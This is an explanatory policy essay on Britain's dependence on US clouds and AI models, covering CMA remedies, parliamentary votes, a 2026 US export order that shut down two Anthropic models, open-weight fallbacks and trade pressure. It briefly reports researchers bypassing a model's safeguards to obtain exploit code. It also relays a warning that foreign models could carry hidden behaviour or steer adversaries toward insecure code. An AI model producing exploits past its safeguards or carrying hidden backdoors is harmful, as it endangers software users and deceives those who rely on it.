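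Computer Weekly's *Data dive* later used the public internet records of 19 government departments and ten councils to identify the companies that handle their email, web addresses and logins. It rated 28 of the 29 bodies (96.55%) as exposed to US jurisdiction. Yet about two-thirds of the 2,823 connections it found belonged to the government's own or local infrastructure, and fewer than a third to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The US connections still matter because if a supplier that handles logins or web addresses goes down, staff and the public may be unable to reach systems that the government runs itself.

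Verdict reports that Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, told the Public Accounts Committee that officials had tried to favour British cloud companies, but the best-placed one, UKCloud, went bust in 2022, leaving the hyperscalers as the only workable alternatives. He did not think the relationship was unhealthy, but admitted that "we do not actually have as much leverage as we think we might".

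Simon Hansford, UKCloud's former chief executive, blames its collapse on an unstated government preference for the hyperscalers, according to Tech Monitor. If he is right, the government helped cause the shortage that Forzani described. Hansford has an interest in the argument, since he now works for Civo, a British cloud company that competes with the hyperscalers. Civo also has an interest in the results of its June 2025 survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers, in which 83% worried about the effect of geopolitics on data sovereignty. A more useful result is that 35% did not seem to know how their data was stored or under which country's law.

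### Why so few customers leave

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Across Britain and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google had 5% to 10%. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

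The Competition and Markets Authority attributed the difficulty of switching clouds partly to egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. The technical obstacles may be harder to remove. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a customer moving a service built for one cloud must rewrite parts of it and retrain staff. Microsoft also charges AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charges certain customers of its own cloud, which gives a public body that depends on Windows Server a reason to stay on Microsoft's cloud.

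Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group that campaigns for more competition, blames procurement as well. She told Computer Weekly, in *Breaking the stranglehold*, that public bodies had awarded contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds without competition, then tied themselves in further by promising to spend set amounts with one provider. The CMA, however, did not think such promises harmed competition in their current form. Stewart also put the cost of weak competition at up to £500 million a year. That figure comes from a CMA illustration of what all British customers would overpay if prices were 5% too high, but the CMA did not find that they were.

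### Remedies and their limits

The CMA's inquiry recommended using new powers against both AWS and Microsoft. These powers let the regulator impose rules on the conduct of companies with "strategic market status", a legal label for entrenched market power. In March 2026 the CMA's board opted for voluntary steps on cloud instead. Under the steps set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to drop egress fees for at least 180 days for customers who are switching, and to reduce them for customers who use several clouds. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called this "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Hansford replied that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce.

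The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing and opened a formal investigation into its business software in May. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, covering products such as Windows, Word, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, quotes the CMA as saying that the ability to switch and combine services is increasingly important for "resilience and strategic autonomy". Microsoft disagreed, saying its products are open, work alongside competing services and sell at attractive prices. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. It has also concluded that AWS and Microsoft could do more on cloud (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). In November it began asking cloud developers how they use Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications,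 and the tools that control who may access a system.

Competition policy addresses lock-in and little else. Cheaper Microsoft licences would first benefit AWS and Google, and a ministry that moved from one American cloud to another would be just as exposed to US courts and sanctions. Easier switching would still help a British provider, because customers must now weigh the cost of moving against even a good offer.

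Forty-five MPs signed a motion in January 2026 calling for a binding digital sovereignty strategy. The Liberal Democrat MP Freddie van Mierlo then took up the idea during debates on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. He argued in committee that the country needed to know "whose technology we will rely on" against cyber threats, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). On 16 June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against an amendment requiring a strategy to deal with foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, including by supporting domestic suppliers, as recorded in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

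The amendment would have committed ministers to publishing a plan, but not to buying anything in particular. DSIT had told Computer Weekly in February that data protection law, security standards and commercial rules already helped to protect public services. Those safeguards mainly govern how suppliers handle data. They do less for a department that suddenly loses its supplier, and that is where a plan would have been most useful. The public may be more concerned about this than ministers are. Cawley reported in *'Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls'* (2026) that most Britons now see dependence on foreign technology as a national security issue, though the headline also warned against isolation.

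Aleks Turobov of Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy would go much further. In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (2025), he proposes a law reserving a growing share of non-defence public spending on AI for British-owned firms based in Britain. He argues that a government which can use AI only on one vendor's terms "has rented access", and that guaranteed demand would give British firms a reason to invest and stay.

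His proposal faces two difficulties. First, Britain has promised in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement to treat American bidders equally for many large public contracts, so ministers would probably need to rely on exemptions such as national security. Second, a British AI company may run on AWS, in which case the application would be British-owned but the cloud it runs on would still be American. Turobov's demand for data sovereignty clauses in the contracts could solve the second problem, but only if enough British clouds could meet it.

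Whether there are British alternatives to the US clouds depends on the work. Stewart says that Britain has more than 20 cloud providers, some able to operate at scale, and that they suit systems with steady demand or high security needs. Forzani was looking for a replacement for the hyperscalers' whole range of services, which no British provider offers. Both can be right, and it would make sense to start by moving the systems Stewart describes. A department that did so would be less exposed to the US government, but given UKCloud's collapse, it would have to plan for its supplier going bankrupt.

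Mike Bracken, who used to run the Government Digital Service, thinks the state has more power than Forzani allowed and should use it to set common standards. His example is Notify, which his team built to replace hundreds of separate contracts for sending texts and emails to the public. The government owns the platform, and the companies that deliver the messages compete behind it. Francesca Bria, a professor who also campaigns for digital sovereignty, told him in a debate in June 2025 that standards were not enough while the infrastructure belonged to someone else, and that Europe was "one executive order away" from losing access to it. Notify's model protects against that danger only where another supplier is ready to take over, as many are in text messaging, but few companies could take over a government department's cloud.

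## Washington's leverage through AI models and trade

In September 2025 Hogan Lovells asked whether American technology in Britain might be subject to a "kill switch". Nine months later the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two new AI models, and within hours nobody anywhere could use them. Washington was also pressing Britain over digital taxes and online safety, mainly by threatening tariffs. Access restrictions and tariffs both give Washington leverage, but building more technology at home would protect Britain much better against access restrictions than against tariffs.

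### Nineteen days without Fable

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had lighter ones and went only to selected organisations, to help them find and fix flaws in their software.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on the evening of 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could gain access to the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US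 forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept working.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, likened the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model the company tested, including much weaker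 ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers could repeat that test.

British ministers had reason to expect better treatment than most. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organisations given both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The next day, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Starmer's government had lobbied for a British exemption and that Washington had put the chances at zero. Early access had taught British officials about the models' risks but gave them no say over whether British users could keep using the models.

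On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model again. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its partners abroad could have Mythos 5.

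Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic had developed with the US government. The filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give US agencies earlier access to its future models, as well as computing power to test them. British customers had to accept the new terms that Anthropic had worked out with Washington.

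The immediate damage in Britain was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and those that had could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. The precedent matters more because Washington cut off its allies without publishing any criteria. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse such instruments once they have proved effective. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later support their argument, although OpenAI had agreed to those.

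Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) emphasises the volatility of American policy, which had reversed in under three weeks. A British ministry choosing a supplier can't plan around a rule that may change within the month. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies secrecy as a further difficulty. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government previews of new models, with a classified threshold for which ones qualify. Decisions about who may use a model are therefore moving out of open politics and into national security, where a foreign customer has little chance of learning the reasons.

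### Why a British data centre would not have helped

The department relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person in every country.

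Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lifting the controls did not settle whether the department had the power to impose them.

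The order would still have applied even if Anthropic had served its British customers from a data centre in North Tyneside, as OpenAI planned to do with Stargate UK. It bound the company and covered transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments from America. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the model's supplier had to comply, regardless of who owned the machines the model ran on.

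Hosting in Britain might even have strengthened Washington's legal position. Rozenshtein argues that export law most clearly covers a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. When a British customer uses a model on an American server, the weights stay in America, so the department's authority is open to challenge. Anthropic would have to export the weights to put them on a server in Britain, and the department's authority over that export would be much harder to challenge.

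A British operator with a usable copy of the model could in theory have ignored the order. But companies that sell closed models guard their weights closely, and few operators would want to defy Washington. Nscale would have especially strong reasons to comply, because it uses Nvidia chips and plans to list in New York. A data centre in Britain protects against an order like this only if its operator has the legal right and technical means to run the model without the supplier.

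### What Britain could run for itself

Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain can have that protection for inference but not for training frontier models. On current trends, a single training run for a leading model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips already costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Catching up with an older model is much cheaper, since better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build a model as good as the previous year's. That would be enough for many public services, but may not be enough to defend against attackers using newer models.

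They estimate that secure domestic inference for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a rough figure for countries that start with little, and Britain's larger public sector might need more. Even so, it is well below the £1.6 billion ministers have set aside for sovereign AI. They also recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, store an open-weight model as a fallback and regularly practise switching to it.

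Those precautions would limit the damage from a shutdown but wouldn't prevent one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call Britain's remaining exposure "chiefly diplomatic" and want guarantees from Washington, including published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They compare AI with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis despite decades of alliance. The comparison helps explain why a country might want its own AI models, but it is less useful for estimating the cost, because models, unlike a navigation system, need replacing every few months to stay competitive. Washington's refusal to exempt Britain in June suggests that the guarantees will be hard to get.

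The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, had prioritised access to the best models. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, published by the institute in January, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) define sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices and reject self-sufficiency as too slow and expensive. They propose that each country decide which parts of its AI systems to control, which to influence through regulation and purchasing, and which to leave to foreign suppliers. They think dependence can be acceptable if a government negotiates it, for instance by securing technology transfer. They warn against adopting a system wholesale without the capacity to change or audit it.

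Song and colleagues advised governments to secure "predictable access" to frontier models, but the events of June, five months later, showed that Britain's access was not predictable. They had allowed for disruption by recommending a minimum of domestic computing power for services such as health care and national security. Their main example of negotiated access is the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export controls and limits on its work with China. Britain might get firmer guarantees on similar terms, but it would lose some freedom in its foreign policy.

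After the shutdown, Chatham House agreed with the Blair institute that Britain should not try to outbuild the United States or China and should aim for enough capacity at home for critical inference. They differ mainly on where Britain's bargaining power should come from. Song and colleagues emphasise strong, coordinated demand at home and national specialities that other countries need, while Chatham House wants middle powers to pool their resources. Under its proposal, spare British capacity would go to start-ups, universities and a shared set of technologies, and public money would back open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth. NATO members could also agree common cloud standards so that they could buy together and change supplier more easily.

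A coalition would be a bigger customer than Britain alone, though its members would have to agree on what to buy. Chatham House concedes that the frontier models and most of the computing power are in the United States, so a shared system would at first have to run American or open-weight models.

### How good the open-weight fallback is

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a user who has downloaded it. The Tony Blair Institute has urged Britain, Japan and European countries to make open-source AI a national priority, arguing that they can gain more from adapting models than from building rivals to ChatGPT. Whether an open-weight model could replace a closed one in an emergency depends on the task.

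In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart examined the cyber security capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report how it compared with the leading closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control over what code runs, out of 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |
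| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than these results suggest. Even so, the gap between closed and open-weight models is large. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber security, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

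The gap is smaller across a broader range of tasks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. A department that summarises documents or checks routine code would hardly notice that lag.

The best American open-weight model was about six months behind by the same calculation, so the strongest fallback is Chinese, which carries political risks. In July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta were among the companies that publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights rather than relying on a hosting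 service, because neither government could erase a copy already stored in Britain. However, that copy would gradually fall behind newer models. Song and colleagues also warn that a foreign model might contain hidden behaviour or be more likely to suggest insecure code to its maker's adversaries.

Britain would also need computers ready to run a model such as Kimi K3. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for it. Isambard-AI has enough chips, but researchers already use that computer, and serving the whole of government would mean running many copies of the model at once.

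A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI and plans to release it in late 2026. Using it would reduce the worry about the Chinese origins of models such as Kimi. But Isambard-AI is far too small for frontier training, so the British model will probably trail both Kimi and the closed American models. It may be most useful for sensitive work in which knowing how a model was made matters more than how capable it is.

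### The deal as a bargaining chip

The Technology Prosperity Deal gave Washington something else to withhold, because it was tied to the wider trade agreement of May 2025. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, three months after Trump and Starmer signed it. American complaints included British trade barriers in cars, pharmaceuticals and steel, according to ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. The United States also objected to the Digital Services Tax and online safety rules and, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, to British restrictions on American farm products.

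Talks restarted in February 2026, but the two governments continued to disagree about the tax and online safety. In late October Kirkwood still described the deal as only partly revived.

The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from Britain. ITPro puts the proceeds at around £800 million a year, which is more than the Sovereign AI Unit's fund. The United States objects that the tax discriminates against companies such as Google and Amazon. The tax rules do not mention nationality, but the thresholds catch the largest American technology companies. Starmer's government almost cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs, and the Trump administration has since threatened 100% tariffs on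 countries that introduce digital taxes.

Kirkwood thinks online safety may be even more contentious. The Online Safety Act requires companies to protect users from harmful content, and in June 2026 Britain went further by banning under-16s from social media. The US Embassy warned that the new rules would burden American firms. Ministers can weigh a tax's known yield against a tariff, but the monetary value of a child-safety law is much harder to estimate, and giving one up for a trade deal would be difficult to defend to voters.

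Kirkwood's main concern is that ministers may trade away the power to regulate technology companies for a deal of doubtful value. Her doubts about its value are well founded. Suspending the deal delayed joint research and work on standards, but it did not stop Google from running its data centre at Waltham Cross, and reviving the deal would not connect the Loughton site to the grid.

Most of this pressure looks like ordinary tariff power. Trump threatened tariffs over the same tax in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and several European countries with similar taxes face the same hostility. Even if Britain had its own clouds and frontier models, Washington could still impose tariffs on British cars and medicines. The shutdown in June was different because it depended on American control of the models and required no tariff.

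Bego, who saw technology and trade pressure combined in the 2025 tariff talks, would object that the two are hard to separate. The Emirati agreement also shows that the United States will attach conditions to technology. But published accounts of the June order attribute it to security concerns and do not mention Britain's tax or online safety rules. A future administration could combine threats to withdraw models and impose tariffs, in which case domestic inference capacity would weaken the first threat but have no effect on the tariffs.

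American AI companies also depend partly on foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue, so cutting those customers off is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge this restraint but note that it did not prevent the order in June. The restraint may have helped to shorten the order, since Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

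### Burnham's first months

Starmer resigned on 22 June, during the shutdown, and Andy Burnham succeeded him that summer. Burnham had indicated he would enforce regulation more strongly and drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism", and Chatham House reported that reducing reliance on American technology was becoming part of his thinking. Kirkwood finds Burnham's approach in office more scattered.

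The Burnham government's clearest move so far has been on tax. In August it said it was willing to discuss the Digital Services Tax with Washington, and the following month campaigners urged Burnham not to trade it away. Politico, as cited by Kirkwood, reported that ministers did not intend simply to scrap the tax and would replace it with "a global solution" once one existed. Burnham can therefore tell Trump that the tax is temporary while the Treasury goes on collecting it, since a global solution needs the agreement of many other governments, including Washington. This position will be harder to maintain if the United States makes the tax a condition of completing the deal.
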